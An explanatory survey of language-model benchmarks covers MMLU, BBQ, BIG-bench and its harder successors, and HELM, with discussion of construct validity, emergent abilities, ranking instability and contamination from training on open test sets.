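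Results on the faulty questions also hint at contamination. A model that knows a subject should often disagree with a wrong official answer. In professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the official answers. This evidence is suggestive at most, because a model can still choose the official answer when a question is merely unclear.

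The errors also limit how high a score can usefully go. A model that answered every sound question correctly and missed every faulty one would score about 93.5%. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists GPT-5.2 at 92.4%. That leaves a gap of about one point, which is roughly how much a change in formatting can shift a score.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, considers MMLU-Pro saturated too, though it is a harder successor with more than 12,000 questions and up to ten answer options each. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* page showed Claude Fable 5.1 in first place with 92.38% and the top ten models within 3 points of one another. The company no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

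### What the average is an average of

A score of 92% on MMLU shows that a model can answer most exam questions in the benchmark's 57 subjects. People have often taken it to show more, partly because the benchmark's purpose was never very precise. Hendrycks and colleagues variously describe MMLU as a test of multitask accuracy, of world knowledge and problem solving, and of text understanding.

The weights in the average are also somewhat arbitrary. MMLU's overall score counts every question equally, so a subject with 1,000 questions has ten times the influence of a subject with 100. Vals AI gives each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects the same weight. Neither method weights subjects by how often people need them. The students gathered MMLU's questions from free online sources, so the mix depends partly on which exams have published practice papers.

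These are questions of construct validity, and they arise for many benchmarks. To see how researchers deal with them, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened them down to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each article, one reviewer answered 21 questions about the ability its authors wanted to measure, the task, the scoring and the conclusions. A second reviewer sorted the answers into fixed categories.

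Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Reasoning, the most common subject area, accounted for 18.5% of the benchmarks. In 61.2% of cases, the ability was a composite of several others, as it is in MMLU. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

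These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the ability and measure its parts separately, remove unrelated demands such as strict formatting, choose items that represent the whole task, and explain the limitations of any data they reuse. They should also check for contamination and keep some items secret, compare models with statistical tests, study the models' mistakes, and justify the claim that the test measures what it is meant to.

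By these standards MMLU has a mixed record. It produces a separate score for each subject, and its creators used those scores to find GPT-3's weaknesses. But developers and leaderboards have usually led with the single overall score, which is easier to compare. Following the advice to study mistakes might have exposed the errors in the virology answers years before Gema and colleagues did, since a capable model that keeps missing easy questions is a good reason to check the answer key.

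### A perfect bias score from models that did not answer

A single number can mislead even the people who computed it, as Anthropic's staff discovered with BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), a multiple-choice test of whether models rely on social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered from the text. BBQ's bias score runs from −1 (answers consistently go against stereotypes) through 0 (no bias) to 1 (answers consistently follow stereotypes).

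Some of Anthropic's models scored 0 on BBQ, which the staff took as a sign of progress. One of BBQ's main developers, who worked at the company, then asked whether they had checked that the models were answering the questions, and the models were not. A model that never picks anyone shows no preference between Maria and John, so the formula correctly gave a score of 0 to models that were, as Anthropic put it, "completely useless" on the test.

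Counting the answered questions would have revealed the problem immediately. The staff missed it at first, even though one of their best engineers had spent a full week implementing the benchmark and the team spent months comparing it with similar tests. They found the mistake because someone at the same company happened to know the benchmark well, and most users of a published benchmark have no such colleague.

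### Separating the abilities behind a score

BBQ also reports accuracy, but this figure has a different problem. The score alone can't distinguish a model that says John is strong because it relies on a stereotype from one that says so because it reads carelessly and overlooks the option to give no answer.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, have tried to separate such causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common version with a single ability, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

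P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of success, and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. If a is 3, the chances are 95% and 5%. A program estimates all these values together from a large table showing which models answered which questions correctly. Ai2's *Fluid Benchmarking* used the method to estimate the characteristics of questions from MMLU and five other benchmarks.

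Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) extends this to several abilities and lets one question depend on more than one. The researchers gave the program results from 100 models on over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, but no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. It found two main abilities, which they identified as general reasoning and safety. MMLU-Pro scores had a correlation of 0.97 with general reasoning, where 1 would be a perfect match. BBQ, which developers usually group with safety tests, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore reflect poor reasoning more than prejudice.

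With this extra detail, BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would get an unseen question right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumed the model would do as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. The two abilities it found, reasoning and safety, are not very surprising because six of the benchmarks tested reasoning and ten tested safety. Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different abilities. The study also included only models from March 2025 or earlier.

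Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about BBQ using a different method. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other tests of bias. This matters because, as Desai and colleagues point out, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new commercial model.

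Desai and colleagues also found that tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning ranked models in much the same way. This gives some support to using a single score, because if models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the others, an average loses little information about which model is stronger overall. Knowledge and reasoning could still be separate abilities. Among children aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary would be strongly correlated because both increase with age. Larger and newer models may similarly improve at many separate things at once, and Desai and colleagues say their analysis did not remove this effect.

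Some of the agreement among MMLU's 57 subjects may come from skill at multiple choice, the format they all use. In the same study, a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests produced a ranking closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests in which models wrote free answers.

For a hospital or a law firm, a model's overall rank is less useful than its score in the relevant subject. MMLU provides subject scores, but they are much less precise than the overall score. In a subject with 100 questions, an accuracy of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 points either way, even if every official answer is correct.

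## BIG-bench and its 204 contributed tasks

One research group chose all 57 of MMLU's subjects, and every question has the same format. The organisers of the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench), which appeared in 2022, wanted much more variety. They let anyone propose a task, and 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

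The aim was to test abilities that researchers thought were beyond the language models of the time. The news article *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that the organisers chose tasks by ten criteria. For example, a task had to make sense to people, be unsolved by existing models, and be "not solvable by memorizing the internet". In one task the model finds a chess move that gives checkmate, in another it guesses a film from a row of emojis, and in a third it plays a role in a mock trial. Other tasks cover Swahili proverbs, sudoku, social bias and reading comprehension in Persian. As with MMLU, the prompt contains at most a few worked examples.

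The open call was a way to find faults that the designers of a targeted test such as HANS would not suspect. A chess player, a Kannada speaker and a linguist who works with phonetic symbols can each think of failures the others would miss, and BIG-bench has tasks in all three areas.

The drawback of relying on volunteers is that they send in tasks that interest them, so the collection isn't a fair sample of anything in particular. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists 210 BIG-bench tasks, including five versions of simple arithmetic.

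### How scores changed with model size

The organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and two Google model families, PaLM and BIG-G, at several sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). A team of people also did the tasks and could search the internet. No model beat the best person on any task, though the best model beat the average person on some. On multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, the best model scored about 76%, the average person 61% and the best person 100%.

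Larger models generally did better, but average scores rose slowly with size. On multiple-choice tasks with three worked examples, BIG-G scored nearly 33% with a few million parameters and around 42% with more than a hundred billion.

This average combined tasks that responded to size in very different ways. Wei and colleagues sorted their 210 tasks by hand, using results from GPT-3, PaLM and another Google family, LaMDA. Their lists give these totals:

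| Effect of model size on the score | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 | unit conversion, general knowledge |
| Stayed near random, then jumped | 67 | word unscrambling, understanding fables |
| Never beat random guessing | 45 | checkmate in one, sudoku |
| None of these | 40 | Boolean expressions, spelling bee |

The 45 tasks that every model failed are the best evidence that the open call worked. They were most common among tasks labelled as visual reasoning (8 of 13), as expected for models that could only read text. But they were also common among tasks involving long texts, computer code, many steps or repeated interaction, all of which matter to people who use these models for work. In the last row, scores on five tasks got worse as models grew, and most of those tasks tested for social bias.

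The 67 jumps attracted more attention. GPT-3 could barely add three-digit numbers until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA could not until 68 billion. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from smaller models. If dangerous abilities emerge in the same way, a developer could test a small model, find none, and then train a larger model that has them.

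The jumps depended on more than model size. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, each more than twice its size, did not. Better training data may explain this. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) describes a short extra round of training that raised the largest PaLM model's score on Navigate, a task about following directions, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

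The model sizes were also far apart. PaLM came in only three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), so a score that seems to jump between the last two may have risen gradually across the untested sizes in between.

### Whether the jumps came from the models or the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and earns a mark only if every step is right. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^10. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 then raises the chance of a right answer from 11% to 60%.

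In the table below, each row improves the individual steps by the same 15 points:

| Chance that each step is right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily, while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model in the second row has about an even chance of scoring zero on 50 items, so a tester might conclude that it can't do the task at all.

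The formula fitted the arithmetic results well, although it treats steps as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not quite true. They asked four sizes of GPT-3 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by how many digits needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

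They then found that more than 92% of the jumps Wei and colleagues had labelled in BIG-bench appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, neither of which gives partial credit. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the measures cause the jumps, because if most BIG-bench tasks use those two measures, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, for which 376 is a much better answer than −9.34. But Jason Wei argued in the 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37. He also pointed out that nobody had shown how to use a smooth measure to predict when a larger model's accuracy would jump.

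The two sides agree more than the word "mirage" suggests. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already checked six BIG-bench tasks and found that as models grew, they gave higher probabilities to the right answers well before their accuracy rose. They didn't think this explained away the jumps in accuracy, partly because measures that give partial credit also jumped on three tasks with written answers.

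The scoring explanation is harder to apply to multiple-choice tasks, because choosing an option doesn't require getting every digit in a string right. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score on these tasks, LaMDA's jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. Suppose a test has four options per question and each letter is correct equally often. A model that is always certain of A gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each letter 25% gets 0.75, which is twice as good, although neither can identify the right answers. A smooth improvement in the Brier score might therefore come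 from models becoming less overconfident, while they learn the answers later and more suddenly.

The 2022 results fit this objection. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options moved together as models grew, then separated at the same size at which accuracy rose. So all-or-nothing scoring probably explains much of the jump in arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers, but less of the jump in multiple-choice tasks.

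The dispute has continued. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that some jumps remain whichever measure is used, and cites a periodic table task as one example. Wei and colleagues had listed a task of that name among those that improve smoothly, so even classifying tasks as smooth or sudden depends on judgement. In October 2026 the textbook-style overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested.

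### Anthropic's attempt to run the suite

Anthropic tried to get BIG-bench working on its systems but gave up. Installing the suite took significant engineering effort, more than the bias test BBQ had needed. Running all 204 tasks took too long, and making them faster would have meant rewriting much of the code.

Some tasks also contained bugs. After finding one in BBQ-lite, a variant of BBQ, the staff had to implement the original BBQ themselves. The list compiled by Wei and colleagues contains two versions of BBQ-lite, and scores improved smoothly with model size on one but got worse on the other. The two versions may measure different things, such as accuracy and bias, but a tester who relied on an overall average would miss the conflict.

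The suite finally proved impractical because it came with no guide to which tasks mattered. To find out, Anthropic would have had to run all 204, check the results and analyse them at length, which it considered a substantial research project even for a well-funded company. It dropped BIG-bench after this experiment. Because the organisers had accepted open submissions with limited vetting, much of the work of selecting tasks fell to users. HELM, another large benchmark from 2022, avoided this by having experts choose the tasks.

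This is one company's experience, and Google evidently managed to run the suite on PaLM, though it had helped build the suite. A benchmark that takes this much work to install is also unlikely to have many independent users, who might find its faults.

In Bowman and Schiefer's interview *Intelligence Testing*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, who had earlier measured human performance on GLUE, says that broad benchmarks such as MMLU and BIG-bench are often "quite distant" from the things people want to use AI systems for. Getting the code to run would not have solved this problem.

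### The reduction to 23 tasks

A much smaller version, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), appeared four months after the original, too late for Anthropic's experiment. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules that produced it. Its creators removed every task that:

- had more than three subtasks,
- had fewer than 103 examples,
- had no human score for comparison,
- used a measure other than multiple choice or exact match, or
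- had a model that beat the average human score.

The 23 remaining tasks include working out the value of a logical expression, detecting sarcasm and naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. BBH has at most 250 questions from each subtask and 6,511 in total.

Because of the last rule, every model initially scored below the average person on every task, at least when it had to answer directly. Some scores were barely better than guessing. With BIG-bench's standard prompts, PaLM's largest model got 55.3% on Navigate and 54.2% on Hyperbaton, a task about adjective order. Both tasks have two options, so guessing would get about 50%.

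BBH was far easier to run than the full BIG-bench. Kearns reports that Hugging Face's second public leaderboard had BBH results for 4,576 models by March 2025, when the company closed it because its six benchmarks no longer tested the abilities that mattered in newer models. By then, leading models were close to perfect on many BBH tasks.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) followed in February 2025. It replaces each of the 23 tasks with a much harder one that needs a similar kind of reasoning. At release, the best models scored between 9.8% and 44.8%, depending on the type of model, according to LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. The new tasks were meant to be harder, so the lower scores are not a sign of brittleness.

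The official score for BBEH is an adjusted harmonic mean of the task accuracies, as *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) explains. A harmonic mean is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/accuracy, so very low scores have a large influence. A model that scores 90% on 22 tasks and 5% on the other has an ordinary average of 86% but a harmonic mean of 52%. This is a sensible choice for a test of uneven abilities, because failing one task lowers the score sharply even when the other results are strong.

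Scores have since risen quickly. Google reports 74.4% for Gemma 4 31B, an open model small enough to run on a single powerful computer. Its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, scored 19.3% without a separate reasoning stage. LLM Stats ranks Gemma 4 31B first among nine models, using the developers' own figures. The site labels these figures average accuracy without specifying which average, so they may not be strictly comparable. Most of the nine models are small, and the best current systems probably score higher. In September 2026, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* described the strongest models' scores on BBEH as modest, which was already out of date.

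### What the smaller tests left out

The selection rules for BBH removed most of what made BIG-bench unusual, including many of the clearest failures that its contributors had found. Of the 45 tasks on which no model had beaten random guessing, only six are in BBH. The 39 missing tasks include Sudoku, checkmate in one, twenty questions and a Python programming challenge. A model that is only guessing will rarely beat the average person, so the rules must have excluded most of these tasks because of their format, their size or a missing human score.

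BBH also has no task on social bias, and only one of its tasks, on translation errors, involves a language other than English. About half of its tasks are what *Watch Your Steps* (2024) calls algorithmic, meaning a conventional program could solve them after extracting the relevant facts from the question. These tasks are easy to mark, but they are a narrow selection from a project that set out to include tasks nobody else would think of.

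Having fewer tasks also makes the average less precise. With random samples, going from 204 tasks to 23 would roughly triple the standard error. But BBH includes only tasks chosen because the models of 2022 did badly on them, so its average never estimated how well those models did in general.

Replacing BIG-bench with the smaller BBH probably made little difference for ranking models. Kearns analysed the BBH results of 4,395 models with a standard statistical method and found one dominant factor behind the task scores, which seemed mostly to reflect model size. If one factor explains most of the differences between models, a few tasks are enough to rank them, and 23 tasks that thousands of models have completed are more useful for this than 204 that a major developer abandoned.

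Cutting BIG-bench to 23 tasks discarded much of the open call's value for finding weaknesses. It would have been better to keep the tasks that every model failed, fix their format and collect the missing human scores. BBEH did not restore those tasks. It replaced each of the 23 with a new one, so the abilities it tests still depend on selection rules from 2022 that favoured tasks that were easy to mark.

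## HELM and testing by a planned list of uses

BIG-bench contained whatever tasks volunteers chose to send in. Later in 2022, researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released a benchmark planned from the top down, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first listed the uses people might have for a language model and the qualities they might want in it. They then chose which combinations to test and stated which important ones were missing.

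In HELM, a scenario is a combination of a task, a kind of text and a language, such as summarising news articles in English. Of the 42 scenarios, 16 are core scenarios covering six tasks that ordinary users would recognise, including answering questions, summarising text and detecting toxic comments. The other 26 test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, producing disinformation and repeating copyrighted text.

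Where possible, HELM measures seven qualities on each of its 16 core scenarios: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to small changes in the prompt, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It covers 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and quality.

A written plan makes a benchmark's gaps easier to see. HELM tests only English, though it includes several varieties, such as African American English. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" lists question answering in neglected English dialects and measures of trustworthiness among the things HELM leaves out.

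The researchers chose the scenarios for coverage and usefulness, and because they were practical to run. They did not weight the scenarios by how often people use a model for each purpose, so the scenarios are not a fair sample of what people do with language models.

### Testing every model on the same things

Before HELM, developers mostly chose their own tests. The average model had published results on 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, or about three. The original papers on two major models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no datasets in common, and several other models had no public results. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models from 12 organisations and raised the coverage to 96.0%.

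Even where results existed, they were often not comparable. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, some developers had fine-tuned their models on its training examples, while others had only prompted theirs.

Under equal conditions, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model. The Anthropic model, with 52 billion parameters, ranked in the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness, although one of its rivals was ten times as large. Both had extra training to follow instructions, and Liang and colleagues suggest that this explains their strong results. The evidence is thin, because the only other models with such training were much smaller ones from OpenAI.

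Measuring several qualities on the same scenario also revealed problems that measuring accuracy alone would have missed. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on a set of elementary science questions. Meta's OPT was the best of the 30 models at predicting the text of tweets, but it needed 2.11 bits per byte for African American English and 1.51 for White English. Fewer bits mean better predictions, so OPT did about 40% worse on African American English.

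### Robustness and the effect of typos

HELM tests for brittleness to surface form within its ordinary scenarios. For each item, the researchers make altered copies, for example by adding typos, and take the model's worst result across the versions. Robustness is the average of these worst results. The fairness measure works the same way, with changes such as rewriting the item in another dialect.

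This standard is demanding because the model must answer every version correctly. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each of four versions correctly. Typos don't lower its average accuracy, but it gets all four versions right only 66% of the time (0.9^4). The arithmetic is the same as for pass^k, with versions in place of attempts. A gap between accuracy and robustness can therefore reflect general inconsistency as well as a specific sensitivity to typos.

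TNLG v2 from Microsoft and Nvidia, the largest model in the study, scored 72.6% on the original questions in NarrativeQA, which asks about stories from books and film scripts. This was the third-highest accuracy of any model tested. Its worst-case score, under changes that should not have mattered, was nearly half lower, at 38.9%.

This was one of the more serious drops. In general, the more accurate models were also more robust, and text-davinci-002 led on both measures. For this reason, the Stanford group left out the altered copies when it made a cheaper version of the benchmark the following year, described in *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023).

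The correlation between accuracy and robustness is a good reason to leave robustness out of a ranking, but it doesn't show that models are robust. If typos lowered every model's accuracy by 30 points, accuracy and robustness would be perfectly correlated, yet every model would be brittle. Finding out how a particular model handles careless typing still requires testing it. TNLG v2, for example, was accurate on NarrativeQA but much less accurate when the input was altered with changes such as typos.

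### What it cost

Liang and colleagues made 4,939 runs, each of which tested one model on one scenario. The runs used 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Access to the commercial models cost $38,001, and the open models took about 19,500 GPU hours, which is more than two years on a single GPU.

An average run therefore needed about 3,500 queries of 700 tokens each. Part of this total came from the altered copies, and part from running each item with three different sets of worked examples, since the choice of examples can change the answer. The money went to both more kinds of task and more versions of each item. Testing agents later cost much more, but HELM's costs were high for a university group that wanted to add each new model as it appeared.

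Liang and colleagues described the original benchmark as "quite heavyweight". The lighter version, HELM Lite, has ten scenarios, uses one set of worked examples and takes at most 1,000 items from each scenario. It covers five of MMLU's 57 subjects and five of the 162 tasks in a collection of legal questions. It also dropped calibration, because many companies were by then hiding their models' probabilities. These reductions allowed it to add medicine, law and translation, which the original had not covered.

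### One prompt for every model

HELM gives every model the same kind of prompt, usually with five worked examples, and this format suits some models better than others. A base model, which is trained only to continue text, tends to follow the pattern of the examples. A chat model is trained to reply to people and may answer in full sentences that the scoring program can't parse, as Claude 3 did on MMLU.

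For HELM Lite, the researchers added an instruction to the prompts for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, telling the models to work out the pattern from the examples and copy its format. This helped, but models still lost marks for correct answers in the wrong form. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4, which the researchers attributed to GPT-4 Turbo being worse at following instructions.

Critics can reasonably say that a standard prompt measures how well a model suits that prompt, since a developer who knows the model would write a different one and get better answers. Liang and colleagues accept that a model may do poorly on HELM and well elsewhere. They kept the prompts simple and generic because they wanted developers to build models that respond reliably to plain language, without "model-specific incantations". The HELM Lite team added that strictness about format is fair when a program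 will read the output but hardly matters when a person will.

The first of these reasons is a good one for a test of brittleness, but one standard prompt can't show whether a model works only with special wording. Liang and colleagues found that changing details of the prompt could move the same model's score on the same scenario from about 30% to 80%. A standard prompt treats every model the same way, but with a range that wide, a model's score depends on where in its own range that prompt happens to fall. Testing with several standard prompts and reporting the spread would solve most of this problem, but it would take several times the compute.

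HELM publishes every prompt and response, so a reader who suspects that formatting explains a low score can check them for this. Mai and Liang published the same material for their MMLU results.

### From many scenarios to one ranking

HELM's scenarios use different scoring rules, so an ordinary average combines scores that measure different things and is hard to interpret. On the HELM Lite leaderboard in May 2025, the best translation score was 26%, on a measure of word overlap, while the best score on the elementary science questions was 97%.

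HELM's answer was the mean win rate. In each scenario, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats. If there are M models and S scenarios,

mean win rate = (1/S) × Σ (models beaten in the scenario) / (M − 1),

where the sum runs over the scenarios. A model that is best at everything gets 1 and one that is worst at everything gets 0. The units of the original scores no longer matter.

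The weakness is that a model's result depends on which other models are in the comparison. For example, suppose three models are tested on five scenarios. In three scenarios, A comes first, B second and C third, and in the other two, B comes first, C second and A third.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate in each of the first three scenarios | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Win rate in each of the other two | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
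| Mean win rate with all three models | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Mean win rate without C | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |

Without C in the comparison, A leads B by 0.6 to 0.4. With C included, B leads A by 0.7 to 0.6, even though neither A nor B has changed. The lead changes because B beats C in all five scenarios, while A beats C in only three.

One can defend the first ranking because C's results show that A's losses are worse than they looked. A finishes behind even a weak model in two scenarios, which is useful to know about a model with uneven abilities. But C is in the comparison only because somebody happened to test it.

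Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, saw the same thing on HELM itself. The top two models, text-davinci-002 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere Medium, a weaker model from the same company. Perlitz and colleagues expect this to be common, because companies often release a model in several sizes with similar strengths, and each smaller version adds some easy wins for the largest one.

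A company could even do this on purpose. In an example from Perlitz and colleagues, one model scores 12, 12 and 8 on three scenarios and its rival scores 10 on each, so the first model leads. Adding a third model that scores 9 on each makes the first two tie. Adding a copy of the third model then puts the rival ahead, by 0.78 to 0.67. The researchers doubt that anyone would cheat this way, but think a benchmark should reward only better results.

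### How much of HELM the ranking needs

Perlitz and colleagues also asked how much HELM's ranking depended on its scenarios and items. They drew new sets of 16 scenarios at random from the original 16, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ranking 1,000 times. Neighbouring models near the top swapped places in about 22% of the draws. When they counted HELM's 40 underlying datasets separately, the figure fell to 14%.

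Using fewer items made much less difference. The ranking was nearly the same with a tenth of the items, and models still fell into the same small groups with one four-hundredth of them.

Most of this follows from the formula for the error of an average over tasks. HELM has 16 core scenarios and about 65,000 items. If accuracy again varies between tasks by 20 points, the error in a model's average is at most about √(20²/16 + 50²/65,000), or 5.0 points. Cutting the items to 650 raises that limit to 5.4 points, while keeping all 65,000 items but only four scenarios raises it to 10. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the choice of scenarios, so a tester who needs to save money should cut items before scenarios, although HELM Lite cut both.

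Perlitz and colleagues turned this into a procedure called Flash-HELM. It tests a new model on a sample of 20 items and estimates its rank. If the model is clearly outside the top 20, the test stops. Otherwise, the sample grows to 50, then 200, then 1,000 items, and only a model that might rank first is tested on the full set. On seven new models, the estimated ranks stayed close to the official ones, and computation fell by a factor of often 100 or more and up to 200.

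These savings apply to ranking models, but 20 items are far too few for finding their faults. A failure that affects one item in 100 has an 82% chance of not appearing in a sample of 20. Perlitz and colleagues also recommend varying the prompt from item to item instead of trying every item with all three prompts. This gives a steadier average for the same money, but the tester can no longer tell whether a different prompt would have changed the answer.

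HELM later adopted Flash-HELM, and in June 2025 Stanford CRFM (2025) added a second method, adaptive testing. It uses the simplest form of item response theory, which considers only a model's ability and each question's difficulty. The researchers estimated the difficulty of more than 78,000 questions from the results of 183 models. The program then picks the most informative questions for the model being tested, so a strong model gets fewer easy ones.

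The method predicts results fairly well. Given one correct and one incorrect held-out response, it rates the correct one as more likely to be correct 83% of the time. But it would be a bad way to look for brittleness. The most informative questions are the ones a model has about an even chance of getting right, so the method would give a strong model few easy questions, where failures are least expected.

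### The trade-off between variety and a stable ranking

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark as an election. The models are the candidates, and each task is a voter who ranks them. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that no method of combining such rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. With at least three models and three tasks, no method can do all of these:

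- avoid letting one task decide the whole ranking,
- place A above B whenever every task does,
- decide between A and B only by how the tasks rank those two, and
- work for every possible set of task rankings.

Mean win rate meets the first two conditions but fails the third, as the example with A, B and C shows. The theorem implies that any other way of combining ranks would also have a fault.

Zhang and Hardt studied 11 benchmarks that rank models by win rate, three of them from HELM. On each, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models that, when added, would most change the order of that top group. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one leading model could move by at least half the length of the top group's ranking. For HELM's accuracy ranking, where the top fifth is 13 models, that would be six places.

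Returning to average scores avoids Arrow's theorem, which applies only to rankings, but creates a similar problem. Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that use averages, and replaced some of the official answers in a task with random ones. This brings the models' scores on the task closer together without changing their expected order, so the task has less influence on the average. They again searched for the combination of changes that most disrupted the ranking. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks rank models similarly, the largest move by a model was a third of the ranking. On Hugging Face's first public leaderboard, whose six tasks rank models much less consistently, a model could move by 86% of the ranking, or about 85 places out of 100.

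In both kinds of benchmark, rankings were less stable when the tasks disagreed more. The correlation was stronger for averages (0.96 on one measure of stability) than for win rates (0.61).

Both searches looked for the worst case, and the random answers could replace up to 99% of a task, so ordinary changes would affect the rankings less. The 100 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were the best of thousands and probably had similar scores, which makes large changes in rank easy. But when Zhang and Hardt left at least half of every task intact, a model could still move by 45% of the ranking.

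An overall ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted unless every task ranks the models in the same order. A benchmark meant to reveal uneven abilities needs tasks that rank models differently, so its overall ranking will always be partly arbitrary. The results for each scenario don't depend on these weights. In HELM Lite's first results, GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate, but Yi 34B was best on NarrativeQA and Llama 2 70B was best at answering search queries from memory.

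### Small models that memorised the test

Because HELM is open, anyone can download its test items and answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (Hasan, Babar and colleagues, 2025) showed how much a dishonest developer could gain from this by training small models directly on HELM Lite's test sets. The models dated from around 2019 and 2020, and none had more than 250 million parameters.

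In one experiment, they trained each model on nine of the ten scenarios and kept the last one back. The table compares a version of BART, a model with 69 million parameters, with the best scores on the official leaderboard on 1 May 2025:

| Scenario | Best official score | BART trained on the test sets |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 88.5% |
| Legal questions | 75.7% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 99.5% |
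| GSM8K | 95.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 98.0% |
| Translation | 26.2% (Palmyra X V3) | 73.8% |
| Elementary science (kept back) | 97.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.0% |

BART beat the best official score on all nine scenarios it had trained on but got nothing right on the tenth. Guessing would have scored higher on a multiple-choice test, so the model probably failed to produce usable answers. A model with this record would have a mean win rate of 0.9, because it would beat every rival in nine scenarios and lose to every rival in one.

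Another small model, T5-small, averaged 87.9% on the scenarios it was trained on and 5.3% on the one left out. Training on a single scenario gave the same pattern, with a score of 94.7% on that scenario and an average of 4.9% on the others.

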